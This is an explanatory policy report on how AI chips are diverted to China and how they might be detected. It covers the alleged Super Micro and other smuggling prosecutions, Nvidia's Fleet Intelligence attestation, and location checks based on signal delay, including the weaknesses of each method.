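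The company's inspection in August 2025 should have uncovered the scheme. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. Citing the indictment, the broadcaster KEYT reports that one auditor was allegedly away from the warehouse, enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer, and received pictures of the servers instead.

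Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 and moved serial number labels onto them. A surveillance camera recorded the work. The Justice Department did not explain in its March announcement what first exposed the scheme or what the Commerce inspectors concluded.

Inspecting a larger sample would not have exposed these replicas, but switching on a few randomly chosen servers probably would have. It was also odd that the servers were in storage, because a company that has just paid for thousands of scarce AI servers would normally want them running. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw about 21 megawatts, which is easy to see on an electricity bill and hard to fake with empty cases.

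Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has denied the charges (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and Super Micro has argued that the accused men deceived it too.

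On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and tied the case to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes servers diverted on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. He and Chang are still at large, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If these allegations are true, customer screening that stopped at Shao's companies would have missed the real buyers, even if every document about those companies was accurate.

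### Other prosecutions

A case in Texas centered on false export declarations. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) sets out the evidence against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. Fox, a BIS special agent, had to show only probable cause in his sworn statement, so its claims about Yuan and the others remain allegations.

According to Fox, a smuggling network used straw buyers to obtain Nvidia hardware, supposedly for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses relabeled the goods with the name of a company that apparently doesn't exist. A shipping company then declared exports to Canada as various kinds of "adapter", left the classification blank and stated that no license was required.

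These declarations went through the government's export database for at least two months. Some of the details would have been easy to check. When agents visited the Colorado address of the company named as the exporter, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of it.

The scheme failed because people talked about it. On May 10, 2025, a logistics company representative told agents about pallets waiting in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers change the labels, and BIS then detained more than $30 million worth of hardware. The intended recipients thought the agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million for its return, but first they sent six people to open every box and check the contents against an inventory. This check was much more thorough than Super Micro's audit, during which the auditor was allegedly absent.

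In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes summarizes, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States. Exports to those countries didn't require a license at the time, so there was no license to violate or to check the shipments against. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for most buyers.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers in one scheme entered China. If that is true, an inspector who asked to see five of the 130 servers, chosen at random, would have had a more than 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing, provided that nobody had put replicas in their place. In cases like this and Super Micro's, inspectors can rely on small samples, but they need an accurate list of the servers, a free choice of which ones to see and a way to tell a real server from a replica.

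### Trackers and informants

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker can record a shipment's route without the cooperation of anyone at the destination. Investigators can then compare the route with the shipping documents, which can help them build a criminal case.

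Trackers are less useful for routine compliance. A tracker follows only the object it is attached to, and only for as long as it works and stays in place. It can't show who uses a chip after installation. Authorities also need some grounds for suspicion to decide which shipments to track.

Those grounds often come from people. Besides the logistics company's representative, investigators in the Texas case had a cooperating witness inside Yuan's company. According to EconoTimes, Sun's plea agreement in the Super Micro case requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Moving hundreds of servers takes brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and accountants, and any of them may notice inconsistencies in the smugglers' account.

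The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would encourage such people to come forward by setting up a whistleblower program at BIS. The program would pay informants a share of the fines collected from violators and protect them from retaliation. Rewards could be large because a single server order can be worth millions of dollars. They would probably also attract weak or malicious tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

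### How many chips are diverted

Court cases are the best public evidence of how diversion works, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because they include only schemes that someone detected and prosecutors chose to charge. Nobody knows what fraction of diverted chips these cases cover. The true total would be twice the number in the cases if the fraction is half, and ten times that number if it is a tenth.

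The cases also come after a delay. The indictment of March 2026 concerned servers bought in 2024 and 2025. Some suspects are out of prosecutors' reach, and EconoTimes notes that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases it reviewed. An inspection that deters a smuggler, meanwhile, leaves no court record.

Adding up the sums in the cases doesn't give a reliable minimum either, because most are allegations and different charges can cover the same servers, as the two Super Micro indictments may. Some cases also involve chips that were never exported. In one from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand. Still, the alleged amounts are large. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that one company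 owner is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

CSET calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, but considers the exact volume unknown. One of the few numerical estimates comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

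The Super Micro allegations suggest that the lowest estimate for 2024 would be too low for 2025. The scheme allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in less than a month that spring. Assuming an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, those servers would have held between 8,000 and 14,000 chips, about as many as the lowest estimate for all of 2024.

BIS could narrow the range by inspecting some shipments at random. Tax authorities similarly audit randomly chosen returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. BIS currently picks its checks by risk, which is sensible for catching smugglers, but the share of bad results among suspicious shipments can't be used to estimate the share among the rest. BIS has so few officers that every random visit would mean one fewer visit to a site it already suspects.

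## Signed measurements from the chip itself

The replicas in the Super Micro case could allegedly pass for real servers because anyone can copy or move a printed serial number. A secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy. The chip can use the key to prove over a network that it is genuine and to sign a description of the firmware it is running.

Engineers developed this procedure, called attestation, for ordinary computer security. A bank, for example, might use it to check that another machine is safe before exchanging data with it. Attestation is less suited to export auditing, because an auditor mostly needs to know whether the machine is still in the right country and in the right hands.

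### From challenge to result

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a document from the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, names the parties involved. The Attester is the device that produces information about itself, and that information is the Evidence. The Verifier appraises the Evidence under a policy and issues Attestation Results. The Relying Party uses those results to decide whether to trust the device. For an AI chip, the procedure goes roughly like this:

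1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia's terms for its attestation services describe a key pair unique to each device.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes hashes of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and of some of its settings. These hashes are the "measurements".
3. The Verifier sends a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before.
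4. The chip uses its private key to sign the measurements and the nonce as a single message. This message and the chip's certificates make up the Evidence.
5. The Verifier checks the signature and the certificates. The chip's certificate bears the signature of another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to the maker's root key, which the Verifier already trusts. The Verifier can also check whether the maker has revoked any of these certificates, for instance because someone stole a key.
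6. The Verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the maker's genuine firmware should produce.
7. The Verifier sends the result to the Relying Party, which could be a bank, an exporter or BIS.

Steps 5 and 6 can fail for different reasons. If the signature is invalid, the device may be a fake, or someone may have altered the message in transit. If the signature is valid but the measurements don't match, the chip is genuine but its firmware isn't what the Verifier expected, perhaps because it is out of date. A bank has good reason to avoid such a machine, but an export auditor has still learned that the chip exists and is working. An auditor who sees only "pass" or "fail" can't tell these cases apart, and might investigate a company for smuggling when it has only been slow to install an update.

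### Why the challenge has to be new

Without the nonce, a smuggler could record one valid answer and reuse it forever. Suppose the Singapore company from the earlier examples saves the signed measurements from one of its chips on Monday, sells the chip on Tuesday, and sends Monday's message again on Wednesday. The signature is still valid because the chip did sign that message, and the measurements still match.

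The nonce prevents this "replay" because Wednesday's message has to contain Wednesday's number, and only the chip's private key can sign it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes nonces as the common way to show that Evidence is fresh. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a manual for one of its network processors, specifies a 32-byte nonce, which allows about 10⁷⁷ values. A Verifier that challenged a million chips every day for ten years would use fewer than four billion of them, so nobody can collect answers in advance and hope that one will match a future nonce.

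This works only if the chip's operator doesn't choose the nonce. An operator who chose it could have the chip sign a year's worth of answers in advance and then sell the chip. The Verifier should also reject answers that arrive too late.

A nonce doesn't prevent relaying. If the Singapore company has moved the chip to another country, it can forward Wednesday's challenge over the internet, have the chip sign it there, and send back an answer that is genuine and fresh. But forwarding takes time, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

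### Fleet Intelligence

The main deployed example is Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia service that data center operators use to watch for overheating, faults and idle machines. It also performs attestation.

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects signed measurements from the chip while it is running, and the signature relies on certificates stored on the device. The agent sends this Evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which acts as the Verifier. NRAS compares the measurements with Reference Integrity Manifests, files of expected values that Nvidia generates for each build of the chip's startup firmware. It returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard. The check runs once a day, or whenever the operator requests it.

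The agent only reads data and can't change how the server is set up. Its code is public, so a suspicious operator can inspect what it collects. Nvidia's *Usage* guide for the agent gives expected limits of 500 megabytes of memory and 1 percent of the server's processor, so the load on the server is a weak excuse for refusing to run it.

As well as a pass or fail result, NRAS issues a signed token in a standard format, which another party can verify without trusting the operator's dashboard, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service. NRAS also collects the IP address and unique identity of each chip it checks. These could help an investigator, but Nvidia collects them to run and secure the service and troubleshoot problems, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for those purposes.

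Operators can also download an inventory of their machines with the current integrity results. Version 1.5 of the service added the option of a signed copy, which Nvidia's *Reports* page recommends for regulatory compliance, audits and supply-chain checks. The signed download contains a spreadsheet and a signature that covers the whole file and the time Nvidia generated it. Anyone with Nvidia's public key and a free program can check the signature, so if the Singapore company deletes eight rows before sending the file to BIS, BIS can tell that the file was changed.

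The signature covers whatever is in the file, including anything the operator typed in. It doesn't show that the file is complete, because operators can filter a report by location, group or tag before they download it. An auditor should either find out which filters the operator used or download the report in person.

Attestation data may also be deleted before a long investigation ends. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which operators can change, while the EAR's record-keeping period is five years. A company that treats attestation results as export records should therefore regularly save signed reports and the public key instead of relying on the service to keep the data. If Nvidia replaces its signing key, it will provide only the new public key and expects customers to download their reports again with new signatures. That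 presumably works only while Nvidia still has the underlying data.

### Older chips and other makers

Fleet Intelligence can monitor several generations of Nvidia chips but can attest only the newest:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
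| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

For the first three generations, the service receives temperatures, power readings and serial numbers but no signed proof that a genuine chip produced them. The operator controls the server, and the agent's code is public, so a skilled operator could in principle write a program that reports plausible readings from servers it no longer has.

This leaves out a lot of important hardware. The H200, which BIS may now license for China case by case, is a Hopper chip. Many of the servers bought in 2024, the first year of purchases covered by the Super Micro indictment, probably held Hopper chips too. Data centers will keep using Hopper chips for years, and the chips are still valuable enough to smuggle.

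Hopper chips can also attest when they use confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data during processing so that the data center operator can't read it. They were the first Nvidia chips to have this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as the step that lets a remote customer check what is running before trusting it. But the mode also needs a suitable main processor and a special setup. When *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) appeared, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in this mode in production. Few neoclouds, the companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, are likely to have set up their older servers for it.

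Fleet Intelligence has the opposite limitation. According to Nvidia's installation instructions for the agent, its attestation applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode. A neocloud that rents out Blackwell servers in that mode might need other proof, such as the checks its customers run.

The service doesn't cover other makers' chips. The January 2026 rule also applies to AMD's MI325X, so an auditor at a data center with both Nvidia and AMD chips would need other evidence for the AMD chips. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's protected computing environment as the only one for AI accelerators that was arriving on a large scale. If AMD or the large cloud companies that design their own chips offer something comparable, auditors will need a common way to read the results.

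### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia first presented the software as an opt-in service to help data centers keep their chips running, not as an export control tool. It also stated that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. *Tom's Hardware* pointed out in "Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs" that an opt-in tool might do little against smugglers, who would have no reason to install it.

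Pressure on Nvidia grew in the autumn of 2026 as more evidence of smuggling emerged. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States, so they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, calls the program a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

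The announcement of the requirement gives no start date or penalty for refusing, and it doesn't specify whether the requirement covers chips that neoclouds already own or only new orders. Because the requirement comes from Nvidia and not BIS, a neocloud that ignored it would be breaking its supplier's terms but not necessarily the law, unless BIS made attestation a license condition. For now, Nvidia's most obvious sanction is to stop selling to the customer, as it did with Megaspeed.

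Some sellers may adopt the tool voluntarily. International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that it would gladly use the tool if this helped its customers get approval for chips (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. For comparison, the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone is 140,000. Nvidia does not break its figure down by generation, so some of those chips may be too old to attest. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so a straw buyer could avoid it by posing as a trading company that buys servers for resale or a manufacturer that runs its own data center.

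Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed among the subjects. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to the committee's chairman that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes Nvidia's summary of his testimony to Congress that week. The summary presents Fleet Intelligence as one of the company's safeguards and sets out a framework under which chips' identities and locations would have to be verifiable.

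In his prepared opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Jensen Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Fleet Intelligence could make such denials harder to sustain, because investigators can infer that a company knew about diversion if it consciously disregarded the data. If 2,000 of a customer's chips stopped reporting in the same week and Nvidia kept shipping to that customer, investigators would want to know who had seen the data.

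### What a passing result establishes

Of the six facts, attestation best establishes the first, which chip it is. An empty case with a convincing label has no key, so it can't pass. If the inspectors in the Super Micro case had required each server to attest, the alleged replicas would have failed unless someone had relayed the challenges to the real machines. An inspector could guard against relaying by disconnecting a server from the network, sending it a nonce directly and checking the signed answer later.

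The auditor still has to link the key to the paperwork. A device certificate identifies a chip, but a packing list is more likely to give a server's serial number, so the auditor needs the maker's records to connect the two. Software can also report the wrong serial numbers. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.3 mention a bug that made some GB200 chips show up with duplicate serial numbers. An auditor counting unique serial numbers would have found too few chips, but counting distinct keys would still have given the right total.

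Attestation can show that an operator has at least a certain number of chips, but not that it has no more. If 800 different keys respond and none have been stolen, at least 800 chips are working somewhere. This helps in checking that licensed chips haven't disappeared, but is much less helpful for enforcing limits on how many chips a company may have. An operator with 1,600 of the hypothetical chips could enroll only 1,400 and appear to be below the remote-access control's threshold, which 1,500 would reach.

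The signed result contains no information about the chip's location. Fleet Intelligence has a location field, the "compute zone", but the operator fills it in. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the agent passes this label to the service, and machines without one appear as "Unassigned". A company could move a server to Shenzhen, leave its compute zone as "Singapore" and get a signed report that lists it in Singapore. The server's IP address might reveal the move, but the company could hide the address by sending its traffic through Singapore.

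Nvidia may have a better method. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the company has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.6 of Fleet Intelligence do not list this function. Nvidia promises that the tool will verify location for BIS audits, but this depends either on a feature that its public documentation hardly describes or on the operator's own labels.

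Attestation does not show who owns a chip. The key stays in the chip when the server changes owners, and a new owner who leaves the agent running will keep passing the daily check under the old owner's account. If the Singapore company itself is sold to a buyer in Shenzhen, attestation will not detect the sale because the servers stay the same.

Attestation also can't identify the chips' users. The measurements cover firmware and configuration, so a chip gives the same result whether a local bank or a Chinese military laboratory is renting it. In confidential-computing mode, the evidence can also cover the software a customer loads when a rental starts, but not the customer's identity. The hardware coverage has gaps too. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers renting part of a multi-chip Blackwell system could not yet tie the software that manages the links between the chips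 to the attestation evidence. An auditor would therefore have trouble using that evidence to prove how an operator had wired its chips together, which affects how suitable they are for training a large model.

### Reading the silences

The sixth fact is whether the other facts stayed true over time. Daily checks are a big improvement on a visit every year or two, but they cover only the facts that attestation can establish. A year of passing results shows that a chip kept working with approved firmware, but not where it was.

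A chip that never reports may be in China, in a repair shop or still in its box, and the missing reports don't show which. The operator can stop the reports with one command, and Nvidia suggests doing so when retiring a machine. A smuggler can do the same, or never enroll the machine.

An auditor with a complete list of the chips that should be reporting can use missed checks to detect stolen chips. Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 chips and 2 percent of them miss the check on an average day because of faults or maintenance. Those 200 silent chips would be enough to hide 100 stolen ones on a single day. But if the outages were independent and lasted only a day, the expected number of chips that missed three daily checks in a row by chance would be 10,000 × 0.02³, or 0.08, so the 100 stolen chips would stand out by the third day.

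A broken chip can be out of service for weeks, and a network failure can stop a whole building's chips from reporting. The auditor should therefore compare long gaps in reporting with repair and shipping records, and visit the site if the records don't explain them. This would make inspections much more efficient, because an officer could ask to see, for example, the 100 chips that stopped reporting in March instead of choosing racks at random. The officer could then add a random sample of the other chips in case someone had relayed their answers.

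The list is hard to compile because, although Nvidia knows which chips it made, server makers and distributors often know better who bought them. If Nvidia counts only the chips that customers choose to enroll, a customer that diverts half of a shipment and enrolls the other half will appear fully compliant.

### How far to trust the keys

Signed measurements are reliable only if the private key has never left the chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted attestation keys from some processors. A valid signature therefore proves that someone used a genuine key, but the key was only probably still inside the chip.

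In cloud security, physical attacks are usually considered unlikely because data centers have locks and guards. Under export controls, the data center's owner may be the one under suspicion. It can attack a chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes without anyone reporting it.

A smuggler with an extracted key could run a program in Singapore that answered every challenge correctly while the real chip was used in China. The program's response time would be right for Singapore, so it would also pass a check based on signal delay. Verifiers might notice if responses signed with the same key came from two places at once, but not if the real chip never responded.

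Since each chip has its own key, the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. An eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, so each chip is worth roughly $40,000 to $60,000. If extraction costs a few hundred dollars per chip once a laboratory has worked out the method, that would hardly deter a smuggler. If it costs tens of thousands or often destroys the chip, bribing an inspector is probably cheaper. Theft of the keys Nvidia uses to sign device certificates could be worse than either, because the thief could create convincing credentials for any number of chips that don't exist.

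Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate when it learns of a theft, and attestation with the corresponding key should then fail. But the chip can keep working for anyone who doesn't require attestation.

Outsiders also have limited ways to judge how well Nvidia protects its keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, notes that most of the components are closed, and its researchers had to reconstruct much of the design. Nvidia makes the chips, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the Verifier. Involving another company doesn't necessarily change that. Intel's documentation describes a setup with two independent verifiers, but Nvidia's service still checks the Nvidia chip.

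BIS could run its own Verifier, since Nvidia's attestation software also allows checks without NRAS. BIS would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values, but it could choose its own nonces, decide when to send them and keep the results as long as it wanted. A cheating operator would then have to deceive BIS directly and could not rely on mistakes or leniency by Nvidia, which profits from selling it chips.

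## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

A signed answer shows that a genuine chip received a question, but not where the chip was. The time the answer takes to arrive narrows down the location, because a signal can travel only a limited distance in a few milliseconds. Nvidia is developing such a check, and Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

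### From delay to distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. A question and its answer cover the distance between two machines twice, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the answering machine is at most 100*t* kilometers away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give the general formula:

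r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

Here *r* is the greatest possible distance, ρ is the shortest round-trip time measured, *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is the speed of signals in fiber as a fraction of *c*, about 2/3.

A landmark server sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. The verifier must know exactly where the server is. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore challenges one of the Singapore company's chips and receives a signed answer 4 milliseconds later. The chip is then within 400 kilometers of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere else in China.

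But the chip isn't necessarily in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur and a good part of Sumatra are also within 400 kilometers of the city, and sending the server to either place would be a reexport. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is less than 200 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur and can't be in Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can combine several such measurements. Each one places the chip within a circle around a landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

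Even with more landmarks, signal delay can't always distinguish between nearby sites. A data center in the Malaysian state of Johor may be only 30 kilometers from one in Singapore, a distance that changes the round trip by 0.3 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide a difference that small.

The check works best where the nearest forbidden territory is far away. A landmark in Singapore can rule out China even if the chip's reply takes 15 milliseconds. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there can rule out China only if the reply arrives in little more than a millisecond.

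### Why slow networks can't hide a distant chip

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of how browsers could check where a website's server is, cites earlier research that estimated the extra delay at the edge of the network to be about 5 milliseconds. If a round trip includes that delay, the circle's radius grows by 500 kilometers.

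All of these delays make a chip look farther away than it is. An honest operator with a poor connection may therefore fail the check, but a smuggler can't pass it by slowing the network down. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says the result rules out the chip being farther away than it should be.

The guarantee holds only if the signal travels no faster than the verifier assumes. Radio links and some newer hollow fibers carry signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier could use 150*t* instead of 100*t*. The 4-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 600 kilometers of Singapore, which still rules out Hainan.

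Some location services estimate a chip's most likely distance, rather than the greatest possible one, by assuming a typical amount of network delay. This is more precise but easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns about dark fiber, which is cable that carries no other traffic. Signals on such a line avoid the usual congestion, so a service that assumes typical delay will underestimate the chip's distance.

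A landmark can also make the location estimate wrong. Avellar points out that anyone who takes control of one can falsify its timings directly. If a landmark's recorded position is wrong, its circle will be centered on the wrong place.

The chip has to sign each reply with its own key because otherwise any computer in Singapore could answer for it. The landmark sends a fresh random number and measures how long the signed number takes to come back. If the Singapore company has moved the chip to Hainan and left a relay behind, the relay must still send the number to Hainan and wait for the signature, which adds at least 20 milliseconds.

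A smuggler who has extracted a chip's key can respond without waiting for the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. The method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Measurements on rented machines

Alpay and Alpay published some of the few measurements from actual AI hardware. They rented machines in commercial data centers and timed signals between the machines and landmarks at known positions. They tested whether the timings were compatible with the claimed site and with decoy sites elsewhere in the world.

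| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | 3,168 km | Rejected 9 of 11 decoys |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of claimed site; rejected all 11 decoys |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of claimed site; rejected all 11 decoys |

In the Sofia test, the server sent signals to the landmarks. The timings fit both Sofia and Reykjavik, so the researchers needed other network records to choose between them. For the other two machines, they used RIPE Atlas, an existing worldwide network of small measuring devices, and had the devices send signals to the machines. The closest device to the B200 received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79-kilometer circle. The V100 had no landmark that close, so its circle was almost four times as wide.

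One of the 169 devices that reached the B200 reported a reply in under a millisecond, although its registered location was far away. No signal can travel that far and back so quickly, so the registered location was presumably wrong. The researchers discarded the device because its result was inconsistent with all the others. A verifier with only two or three landmarks will have more trouble telling which one is wrong.

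These results are encouraging for a public measurement network not designed for export control. However, the tests were easier than the real task would be. The hosts weren't trying to hide anything, and the decoys that the Sofia test rejected were in distant places like Sydney and New York. An auditor in Southeast Asia would more often have to tell neighboring countries apart.

The tests also timed the server, not the chip. The B200's host didn't respond to ordinary pings, so the devices sent their signals to an open network port, which the server's main processor can answer without involving the AI chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that a relay would fail because it could not reproduce the chip's fingerprint, a pattern of tiny delays in its memory. But one of their full memory measurements takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough to hide the 20 milliseconds that a trip to Hainan adds. A relay could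 answer the timed signals itself and forward the fingerprint test to the real chip. For export control, the timed response would have to be something that only the chip can produce quickly, such as a signature.

Two other systems are closer to that design. Avellar writes that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia's own system will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's version uses the chips' confidential-computing features and should be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. It could probably tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not Singapore from Johor.

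### The 2024 study and its alternatives

IAPS compared signal delay with two more familiar ways of locating a device:

| Method | How it works | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The device works out its own position from GPS or similar signals and reports it | 3 to 100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals |
| Nearby networks | The device reports which cell towers or Wi-Fi routers it can detect | 50 to 500 m | Chips would need an antenna, and the signals are easy to manipulate |
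| Signal delay | Landmark servers time the device's signed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | It needs many well-placed, secure landmarks |

Signal delay is the least precise way to locate a chip, but also the hardest to fake. This suits an auditor who suspects the chip's owner and often only needs to know which country the chip is in. Satellite positioning is better suited to phones, whose owners normally care more about accuracy than security, and its signals have trouble getting through the walls of a data center.

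IAPS considered it easier to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country than to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world. Its study left several problems with the harder task unsolved, but IAPS thought chipmakers should add a delay check for the easier one as soon as possible. It estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

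That was an early estimate for a system nobody had built. The study is now mainly of historical interest, although later proposals still use its basic design and much of its list of attacks.

### What CSET found

The most thorough recent comparison of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers both whether these checks are worth having and which one is best. Its four criteria are that a regulator can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to act on, cheating is difficult, and the check still works when repeated later.

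Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) why only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. Every other method, including satellite positioning and network-based location, fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers compared signal delay with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. In every scenario, signal delay detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

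A result this lopsided suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on any single assumption, such as one about wages or server prices. But it still comes from a model, and running many scenarios doesn't make up for missing facts about smugglers. Nobody knows how many would give up if they faced a location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling that added costs would deter is "unknowable."

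The ranking makes sense because once a landmark is running, challenging another thousand chips costs almost nothing. But an inspector can open a server and question the staff, so CSET recommends using signal delay to find leads and inspections to follow up on them.

It also recommends a centralized system, in which a single organization knows where each chip is supposed to be and reports any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise each new owner might assume the last one was still responsible. BIS would first let companies choose among suitable methods and then, after a testing period, either require particular ones or keep letting companies choose.

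### Costs and technical choices

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial." R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary by Mark Dalton, puts the landmark network in the CSET study at 39 to 500 servers. A system meant only to tell China from Southeast Asia needs far fewer landmarks than one that must locate chips accurately anywhere, which would explain the wide range. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

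Avellar estimates that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is well above the total in the summary of the 2024 IAPS study, even though Avellar cites that study as the source. With 500 landmarks, the annual cost would be $5,000 to $25,000 per server, which seems plausible for a secure machine in a commercial data center.

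Even $12.5 million would buy only about 200 to 300 AI chips. Tavenner mentions an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the system stopped one in a thousand of these, the stopped chips would be worth more than the landmarks cost. But the system would have other expenses, because someone also has to maintain the list of chips, deal with operators whose connections fail and visit suspicious sites.

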